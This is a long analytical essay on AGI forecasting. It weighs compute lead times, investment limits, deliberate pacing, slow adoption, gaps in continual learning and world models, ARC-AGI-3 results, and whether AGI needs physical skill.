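The best argument that growth will slow again is that larger projects have longer lead times, the delay between planning a project and using the result. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre typically takes one or two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, gave a best guess that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.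 With that delay, a cluster of chips worth a trillion dollars would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time suggested. However, Epoch AI allowed that the effect could be half as large, and xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in only 122 days.

There is little sign of this yet at the leading companies. Judging by its spending, OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made that argument. More than a year later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. The long lead times apply to projects bigger than most of today's, so the argument could still prove right around 2028 or 2030.

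Many people expected electricity to run short first. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction. They expect companies to add 43 gigawatts in 2027, while an investor they quote expects only about 25, an estimate he describes as a hunch. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the forecast, but it tracks individual sites and says that just 40 campuses in advanced construction will deliver more than 24 gigawatts in 2027. US spending on data-centre buildings, excluding servers, reached an annual pace of $85 billion, up 73% in a year, according to Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage could move from buildings and power to chips.

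Chips may already be in short supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company short of chips has to choose between using them to serve customers and using them for its own experiments. If it favours customers, research slows even though the total number of chips is still rising.

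A reader could conclude that this constraint has taken hold if the computing power sold each quarter grows less than 1.6-fold over a full year once Rubin chips are shipping in volume. Growth of 1.6-fold would be half the present exponential rate. Growth in the leading companies' own computing power would also need to fall, since they could otherwise escape the slowdown by taking a larger share. If both happen and the capability index keeps rising at 14 points a year, better algorithms are making up the difference and the forecast shouldn't change much.

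### How long investors can keep paying

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also from September 2025, found that exponential growth in computing power, data, energy and investment could continue until 2030. It listed investor sentiment among the most credible reasons that growth might not continue.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. If that rate keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in late 2029, roughly 2% of world output. Only an AI industry that had already transformed much of the economy could support that much spending by one company. Fourfold growth therefore has to end within about three years unless AI becomes far more valuable than it is now.

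*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the current pace will end in about 2029 if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by then. Natural text for training runs out at around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining computation would then take until about 2050, twenty years instead of ten, which matches the halved growth rate in the table above. This estimate covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, whose future the essay treats as uncertain, has also been a large part of recent progress.

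Investors may also hesitate before the money runs out. Epoch AI argues in its essay on lead times that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when the returns are uncertain. Investors will pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last, so they also wait longer to see the returns. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

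In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of the big cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding. Spending won't necessarily fall, since these are large companies and lenders may be willing to fund them, but the expansion increasingly depends on what outsiders believe about AI.

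Nvidia's sales are easy to follow but give a late warning, because deliveries on existing orders can continue for some time after buyers lose confidence. The revenue of AI companies is more informative when compared with their spending on computing power. If a company's revenue just covers that bill today, and revenue then triples each year while the bill quadruples, revenue will cover only 42% of the bill after three years. Losses are harder to interpret. A company may be losing money because it is training models for customers it doesn't have yet. It could reduce those losses by training less, but that would itself slow progress.

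Planned spending is probably the best indicator of whether a lack of money is slowing progress. It is if several of the five cloud companies cut their plans for the following year and leading AI companies cancel leases on data centres they had intended to fill. Companies signed $1.3 trillion of data-centre leases between January and mid-October 2026, so a sudden stop in 2027 seems unlikely. A crash alone probably wouldn't delay AGI into the 2040s, because the buildings and chips would still exist and the surviving companies could buy them cheaply. A delay that long would take a long period of disappointing returns.

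### Slowing down on purpose

Most of the short-timeline forecasts in earlier sections assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In December 2026 a panel from the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters, estimated how likely this assumption is to be wrong. The panel forecast how long "pacing", meaning any deliberate slowing of AI development, would delay TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's expert-level milestone.

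The panel put the chance of a delay of a year or more at 19%, Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned the work. The estimate covers both voluntary pacing by companies and pacing mandated by the US government. The average delay is about eight months and the median about four. Adding these delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts moves its median dates for TED-AI back by seven to nine months. Oscar made this adjustment, and the AI Futures Project hasn't endorsed it.

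The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of the disagreement was about China. If the US slows down alone and China catches up quickly, American leaders will want to end the slowdown, so a long delay probably requires either a large US lead or an agreement between the two countries. The US lead in hardware is large for now. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. American rules would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips.

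The panel was also split on whether the US government would act. Four forecasters put the chance of government-mandated pacing causing a delay of at least one month at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect AGI sooner, which leaves less time to pass a law. Some forecasters thought that voluntary safety measures had already ensured a month of delay.

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring pacing. A bill would need the President's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The panel thought state governments were more likely to try but less able to cause a major delay. Companies could also agree among themselves to pace, though this gets harder as more of them come near the frontier. Several forecasters thought industry-wide pacing would require government action, and that a catastrophe caused by AI would make such action more likely.

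*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a detailed plan to limit how companies use their chips. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift chips from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is too short to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

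Even these ambitious plans would delay AGI by far less than the extended pathway requires. A two-year delay, the longest the Swift panel considered, moves AGI into the 2040s only if it would otherwise have arrived in 2038 or 2039. The seven-to-nine-month adjustment assumes that pacing is equally likely whenever AGI is due, but Oscar expects it to be more likely on longer timelines because governments have more time to act. Someone who already expects AGI in the late 2030s should therefore add more than nine months.

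A pause can also end with a burst of progress. If chipmakers keep producing while research is on hold, developers will have far more computing power when the limits end than they had at the start. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company could quickly move chips from customers back to research, so a year of pacing may delay AGI by less than a year.

A new law by itself is weak evidence that deliberate restraint is slowing AI progress, because the law might require only tests and reports. Strong evidence would be audited figures showing that the leading companies had halved the share of computing power they use for capabilities research and kept it down for a year.

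### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, rather than a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They argued that its effects would spread as fast as people and institutions adapt, though by "normal" they didn't mean that those effects would be small.

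Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each takes time, and where mistakes can kill people, they expect diffusion to lag decades behind innovation. A hospital has to test a system, train its staff, settle who is liable for errors and often wait for a regulator, and a more capable model shortens few of these steps.

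All of this could happen even if AI itself improves quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of transformation. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They see this delay as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs.

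They also doubt some claims about capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. If that gap persists, it will delay AGI itself. This argument is separate from the one about institutions, but people who cite "AI as normal technology" for a late AGI date often conflate the two.

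In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction now combine very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to AI changing the physical world. To bring out the disagreement, she asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries and spacecraft would make each year if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028. People who agree on that date could still expect anything from centuries of progress within months to a modest speedup, or only enough help from AI to keep research from stagnating.

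Cotra adds that people who forecast AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker form of it. Part of the long gap they expect between AGI and its effects may therefore be time AI still needs to become more capable.

Economists' forecasts fit this pattern. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), respondents considered three scenarios for AI capabilities by 2030, regardless of adoption. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists expected annual growth of only about 3.5%. The experts surveyed disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they differed on how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they differed on how fast AI would improve. An economist's forecast of modest growth in 2050 is therefore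 poor evidence for AGI in the 2040s.

Adoption might also turn out to be quick. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast discussion *AI in 2040* said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people had expected "don't seem to exist in practice so far". The growing demand for tokens also suggests quick adoption. But organisations can use AI heavily and still change slowly. A law firm, for example, can use AI every day and still organise its cases, fees and staff as it did before.

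Slow adoption would appear as a long gap between what AI can do and what employers let it do. Suppose AI meets the full standard employers set for people on most tasks in an occupation, at a lower cost, and three years later most employers still assign those tasks to people. Adoption would then clearly be the constraint, and AGI might already exist. If AI still fails that standard, slow adoption is a sensible response to what it can't yet do.

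Slow adoption can delay AGI by reducing investment in chips. Companies that don't change how they work won't pay much for AI, and AI companies need fast-growing revenue to justify buying more chips. If models keep improving but revenue falls well behind spending on computing power, institutions' slow adoption would cause a chip shortage, and that shortage would produce the extended pathway's delay. The length of the delay would depend on how soon AI revenue grew enough for investment to resume.

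## The conservative pathway and new ways of learning

On the conservative pathway, present methods stall short of AGI however much computing power developers have, because they lack something essential that somebody first has to invent. These methods are the four drivers of the central pathway: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use, and agent software. A shortage of chips or money, by contrast, only postpones AGI.

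Critics point to three gaps. The first is continual learning, which means acquiring lasting new skills and knowledge from experience after training without losing old ones. The second is learning efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to learn something. The third is a world model, an internal model of how the world works that lets a system predict what an action will do before taking it. Developers could close one gap without closing the others, so each needs its own evidence.

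The timeline also depends on how big the missing idea is. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress: ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" like the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts like pretrained transformers, the networks behind today's language models. If AGI needs only a standard breakthrough, it could still arrive this decade. Suppose researchers have the same chance of finding the missing idea every year. For there to be a 50% chance that they still lack it in 2050, their yearly chance of finding it has to be about 3% (0.97²³ ≈ 0.50). If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that they still lack it in 2050 falls to 9%. A date after 2050 therefore requires the idea to be both necessary and very hard to find.

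### What the critics say now

Yann LeCun has staked the most on the claim. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models and has raised a reported $1 billion. In July 2026 he said language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can predict the physical world (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, "'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: the next AI must understand the real world"). He granted that language models do very well at code and mathematics, which he described as predictable sequences, but said most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

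Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued with David Silver in 2025 that AI can't learn anything beyond current human knowledge because it doesn't interact with an environment, according to *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026). This no longer holds for mathematics, since GPT-5.6 Sol has solved open problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Reinforcement learning is also arguably the kind of interaction Sutton was asking for, because models learn by trial and error. Part of the objection remains, because models get this practice in training, on problems that developers chose, and not from their own work afterwards.

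For nearly a decade, Gary Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds them, and said the key unknown was how robust this ability is. His position is now harder to classify, because if OpenAI built the missing component with present methods, it didn't require new ones.

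François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has changed his forecast the most. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, which Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) presents as a criticism of the industry's reliance on language models. He also argued that scaling had run its course and had blurred the line between memorised skills and general intelligence (The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*). After Astra's results in September 2026, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) ("GPT-6 Astra muddles benchmarks but brings the AGI forecast forward"). His new forecast may assume that somebody finds a better method, so it doesn't by itself show that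 he now thinks language models are enough.

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). People who say that most of the field agrees with these critics usually cite this result, but it supports the conservative pathway less than it seems to. A researcher who expected one standard breakthrough to be enough could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030. Voss also links the answers to diminishing returns from hardware and training data, which are at least as consistent with the extended pathway as with a missing idea. The survey also predates nearly all the evidence below.

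### Continual learning

A new employee at an insurance firm is much more useful after two months, having learned which claims need a second look and how the manager likes reports written. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers stop adjusting them when they release the model. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". Instead, human experts collect new data and train the models again.

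Developers could keep adjusting the weights during use, but the same weights hold everything the model knows, so a change that suits a new task can wipe out an old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since 1989. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of learning on the job, lists several partial remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, protect the weights that old skills depend on most, or leave the main model alone and train a small add-on. The paper describes all such learning with one formula, which in words is

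(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience)

where U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. "Notes" covers anything the surrounding software saves for the model. With frozen weights, only the notes can change, so today's agents have to rely on workarounds.

| Workaround | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model rereads the record of its work so far | Space runs out, and a new session starts empty |
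| Compaction | The model replaces a long record with a summary | Summaries lose detail |
| Stored notes and skills | The model writes down lessons and procedures for later | It can only save what it can put into words, and may save a wrong lesson |
| Retrieval | Software finds relevant documents and adds them to the context | It supplies facts more easily than skills |
| Further training | Developers train the model on new data | It is slow, needs experts and risks forgetting |

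Khoja and Hiscott call the use of long contexts a "capability contortion", because it gives a false impression of long-term memory and isn't practical over weeks or months.

The ten-domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* support this. Each domain is worth 10 points, and long-term memory storage was the only one in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A model that scored zero there and perfectly in every other domain would get 90%. In August 2026 the project's website still listed no newer model, so the latest official score was 57%, for GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

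*Continual Learning Exam* provides newer evidence from 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task consists of five assignments in one role. Later assignments build on what the agent did and learned in earlier ones, and the agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. Its weights stay frozen, so it can learn only through saved notes and skills. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These results include one chance to revise a failed submission after feedback, which raised the median system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

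These low scores don't show that the agent failed to learn. If an agent had a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reached, it would pass about 46% of all levels and finish about 24% of the ladders, which almost exactly matches the real result. With a constant pass rate, Opus 5 may have learned just enough to keep up as the assignments got harder, or it may have learned nothing while they stayed equally hard.

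Telling these apart requires comparing an experienced agent with a fresh copy. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this by having agents work through five streams of 100 subtasks, either carrying forward the skills they have written or tackling each subtask independently. The difference in performance is the benefit of experience.

*SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports that learned skills help most on tasks with a clear, reusable workflow and can hurt performance on open-ended ones. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026), a paper on how agents could learn from experience, cites two other 2026 studies, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* and *Agent skills can be harmful*. Adding more notes will not necessarily fix this, because an agent that draws the wrong lesson from one case will apply it to later ones.

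Whether AGI requires weights that change on the job is less clear. A developer could gather what thousands of copies of a model learned at work and train the next version on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the model might learn a job in steps a few months apart. This works badly for knowledge specific to one workplace, because many employers wouldn't let a developer train on their confidential files and a separate training run for every firm would be expensive. Continual learning looks close to a necessary precondition for doing most cognitive work if notes can't hold that kind of knowledge, but only helpful if they can.

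### Learning from few examples

Training changes a model's weights slightly after each batch of examples, so a model usually needs many examples to learn a skill, while people often need only a handful. LeCun pointed out in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

The comparison leaves out the sixteen or so years before the first driving lesson, in which the teenager learned to judge distances and guess what pedestrians will do. LeCun himself argued in July that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT. If he is right, people use a lot of data overall, and early on they learn something general that lets them pick up each later skill with little additional data.

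Pretraining does something similar for language models. It requires enormous amounts of text, but afterwards a model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This works less well when the pattern is hard to put into words. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 failed to copy Epoch AI's chart style from samples.

Chollet's lab is working on a different method, program synthesis, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of one of his talks. Such a system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen. A short program that fits three examples will often fit a fourth, so the method could need very little data. The search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

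### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

The best public evidence on learning efficiency comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline, so a model that finds the solution by chance after hundreds of moves gets little credit.

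GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By September, scores had reached 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, all with ARC Prize's standard harness.

Part of the remaining gap came from the harness. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an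 interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the explanation.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness: Astra carries forward only its own notes | OpenAI's harness: its reasoning carries over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 62.7% measures how well Astra learns an unfamiliar game when it has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The 99.9% measures how well Astra learns within one session when it keeps its earlier thoughts. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with OpenAI's, which suggests that Astra's main limitation was losing those thoughts, not thinking too little. Constantin (2026) warns in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many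 people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two used different harnesses. With the same harness, the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

Astra at maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI even after AI could finish the games. The result is strong evidence that present systems can learn from little experience, at least in small, orderly settings.

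But neither figure measures continual learning. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, and the results don't show whether it would play better a month later because of what it had learned.

ARC Prize said before Astra existed that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's games cover very few skills. Their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. By contrast, a manager choosing which of three projects to fund can't start over, may never find out what the other two would have earned, and has to decide what counts as success.

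### A model of how the world works

Before acting, a system with a world model can predict what each possible action would lead to, compare the results and pick the best. LeCun thinks models that learn to predict the next word can't acquire a good enough world model, because text leaves out most of how the physical world behaves.

Dupoux and colleagues add a reason to doubt that learning from observation alone would be enough. A system that only observes has trouble telling causes from coincidences, while one that learns by acting can tell them apart but needs a great many attempts. They propose combining the two. System A learns a predictive model from observation, which reduces the number of attempts System B needs to learn by acting. System M controls when to observe, when to act and which data to learn from, as human engineers do now. An outer process modelled on evolution would tune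 System M and the starting state of the other two. This is a research plan, and they don't claim to have built it.

Present systems can sometimes get around the problem by writing down a world model. In the ARC games, Astra recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize also ran it in a different harness that let it write and run code. By any practical definition, Astra built a world model and planned with it in a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find routes, added the combat rules, modelled how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened.

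Present methods alone may not have produced this ability. Marcus complained that OpenAI had said little about how Astra works, so the model could contain a new idea unknown to outsiders. In that case, a conceptual advance may already have happened, and the conservative claim would be partly right, but its date would be badly wrong.

Astra's models also describe tiny worlds with exact rules. Results on physical scenes are less impressive and mostly older. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a system can tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5 in little over a year, but people averaged 88.9%. In Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, most errors were still visual perception errors in November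 2026.

How much this matters depends on the work. A symbolic model of the kind Astra builds may be enough for a lawyer or programmer, who deals mostly with text and code, but it isn't enough for robots.

### Gaps that closed before

Developers have already closed several of the essential gaps that critics identified in the past. Khoja and Hiscott reviewed the domains where GPT-5 lost points and concluded that ordinary engineering would probably fix its problems with vision, sound, working memory and made-up facts. They thought only continual learning needed a breakthrough, probably a standard one. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had suggested that a model might update its weights while working through a long context, and called such ideas very close to existing ones.

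Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-domain test by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that scores zero on memory storage can total at most 90%, so these probabilities already account for the need to solve continual learning.

The record supports part of this reply. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about five months with the standard harness, even though its makers had built the test around abilities they thought AI lacked. But scale alone didn't close the earlier gaps. Reasoning models were a new idea, even if a modest one, and keeping a model's reasoning between turns required a software change. The history is therefore better evidence that researchers quickly find the ideas they need than that they need no new ones. It is strong evidence against AGI arriving after 2050, but much weaker evidence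 against the view that something is missing.

The gap in continual learning could also take longer to close than the earlier gaps. Developers can check a proof or a game within minutes and run millions of attempts. They may have to wait weeks to find out whether an agent learned the right lesson from its first month in a job, so each attempt gives them much less to train on.

### Eight weeks in an unfamiliar job

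The claim that "something essential is missing" can be tested if it means that a system built with present methods can't learn a new job the way people do.

1. Choose several office jobs with private rules and records that no training data contains.
2. Give an AI and a group of capable newcomers the same instructions, access and feedback for eight weeks.
3. In the last week, give the same new cases to the AI, the newcomers and a fresh copy of the AI without any notes or updates from the job.
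4. Test the AI on a fixed set of older tasks before and after the eight weeks.
5. Count how many cases the AI and the newcomers each needed to reach an acceptable standard.

The results give three measures:

gain from experience = experienced AI's score − fresh copy's score

retention = score on old tasks afterwards / score beforehand

relative experience = cases the AI needed / cases a typical newcomer needed

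Suppose the newcomers go from handling 40% of cases acceptably to 85%, while the fresh copy of the AI handles 65% and the experienced copy 75%. The AI starts ahead but ends up behind because it gains only 10 points with experience, while people gain 45. A one-week trial would have suggested that the AI was better.

A reader might say the AI has learned the job if it matches the median newcomer in week eight, retains at least 95% of its old scores and needs no more than twice as many cases as the newcomer. These thresholds are illustrative. Matching the newcomer matters most because AGI, as defined here, depends on doing the work, and an AI that handles 95% of cases well on its first day has little left to learn.

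To find out whether a system needed a conceptual advance to pass a test, testers have to switch off whatever is new in the system and run the test again, because the pass alone doesn't show this.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A model with frozen weights passes by using notes and retrieval | Nobody needed a new way of learning for these jobs |
| A new learning method passes, and older methods fail even with far more computing power | An advance has occurred and was probably needed |
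| A new method passes first, and older methods pass later with more computing power | The advance brought AGI closer but wasn't necessary |
| Nothing passes, although scores on other benchmarks keep rising | The conservative claim gains support |

The first result, repeated across most kinds of cognitive work, would refute the claim for AGI as defined here. An employer who gets the same work has no reason to care whether the system relied on notes, though defenders of the claim might reply that such a system hasn't really learned. The last result would be the strongest evidence if the Epoch index reached about 198 by the end of 2028, as its trend implies, while the gain from experience stayed near its 2026 level.

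The same trial can address Marcus's question about robustness. In week five, the firm could change one of its rules and announce the change once, in an ordinary email. A competent newcomer would make a mistake or two and then adjust. An AI that relies on notes would have to notice which note was now wrong and correct it without changing the notes that were still accurate.

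## Physical skill and whether AGI needs it

People who say that AGI needs a body may mean that AGI must, by definition, do everything people do, including physical work. This affects only forecasts that use such a definition. They may instead mean that no system can become generally intelligent, even if it only does desk work, without experience of acting in the world. If that is true, it would delay AGI under every definition.

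### Definitions that include physical work

AGI as defined here covers only cognitive work, as do TED-AI and the ten-domain score, while HLMI and the ten-step forecast of AGI by 2043 include physical work. OpenAI's charter is unclear on this, because "most economically valuable work" may or may not include physical jobs such as plumbing. The AGI Society's list of tests includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a home it has never seen.

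The same forecasters sometimes use both kinds of definition. The expert panel's 2050 median is for non-physical work, so slow progress in robotics can't explain why it is so late. But in the "rapid" scenario of *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey of the same panel, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at physical tasks as well.

Comparing surveys doesn't show how many years a physical work requirement adds to a forecast. The panel gave 2050 for a milestone that excludes physical work, three years later than the 2047 researchers gave for HLMI, which includes it. Other differences between the groups and the questions evidently outweigh the effect of including physical work.

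The two Metaculus questions make a better comparison. The stricter one requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and its median in early 2026 was a little over five years later than the median for "weakly general" AI. It also requires harder tests of conversation and knowledge, so the robot requirement probably accounts for less than five years of that gap. In the 2043 forecast, robots were one of the more likely steps, at 60%. Dropping that step would have raised the overall probability from 0.4% to only about 0.7%.

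### The argument from grounding

The claim that intelligence needs a body usually rests on an argument like this:

1. To understand a concept, a system has to connect it to the things it refers to. This connection is called grounding.
2. Grounding requires acting on things and perceiving what happens.
3. Text and video can't supply this.
4. So a model trained without a body can't understand the world and won't become generally intelligent.

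The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the grounding problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. The first premise is plausible for a word like "heavy". It is less plausible for mathematics, where rules largely fix what the terms mean, and AI has helped prove theorems without ever handling an object. AGI is defined here by the work a system does, so whether an AI understands its proofs matters only if a lack of understanding makes its work worse.

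Some evidence for the second premise comes from animals. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten's walking carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to guide its movements by sight normally. This is good evidence that coordinating sight and movement takes practice, but that skill is much narrower than general intelligence. Children with muscle diseases who never crawl or walk can still develop normal language, though they do act in other ways, such as looking, reaching and speaking.

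Action doesn't have to be physical. A coding agent, for example, can run a program, see it crash and try a fix. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning with a pinball-like game they had invented, so no model could have seen it in training. On this game and a pendulum-balancing task, newer models' first attempts were mostly no better than older models', but the newer models improved much more on later attempts. Even if general intelligence requires acting and seeing the results, software may provide enough opportunities to do so.

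The same study is the best test of the third premise, because in it chat models with no robotics training controlled robots, most of them simulated. The results depended heavily on how much of the movement the model had to control directly.

| What the model controlled | Result |
|---|---|
| Each movement of a robot arm | The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove |
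| The motors of a humanoid, directly or through a program it wrote | No model got the robot to stand up from the floor |
| A program for balancing a four-legged robot | Several models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Steering for a four-legged robot that could already walk | Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks |

Models therefore seem to learn a good deal from text and images about what to do, but very little about how to move. The models also failed at tasks that required remembering a layout or keeping track of their own position, which is consistent with the visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. An architect or a surgeon's adviser might need these skills without touching anything, so the argument applies to some extent even to cognitive work.

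But models may just lack the right data, and a model might not have to gather it through its own body. In the first phase of training π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot and the web. The model could still make beds in homes that weren't in its training data. The humanoid maker Figure has had even more success with recordings of people. If a robot can learn from people's actions, its grounding doesn't have to come mainly from its own actions.

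A direct test would be to train two models identically, except that one also gets a large amount of robot experience, and compare them on desk work. If the model with robot experience did much better at planning or legal reasoning, that would strongly support the grounding argument. Results so far give little reason to expect such a gain, except on spatial tasks.

### Why robots lag behind

Language models could learn from text already online, but there was no comparable record of how people move their hands. Developers usually have to create that data by having someone remotely guide a robot through a task hundreds of times. The roboticist Benjie Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that each step toward generalisation seems to take about ten times more data.

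Mistakes are also harder to undo. Nobody can restore a broken glass or an overcooked egg the way a programmer can restore yesterday's code. Each failed attempt takes a real robot longer than it takes a model practising mathematics, may damage the robot, and requires somebody to put everything back before the next attempt.

Robots also need fast control. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while a language model can issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated commands, but a real robot could fall during that delay.

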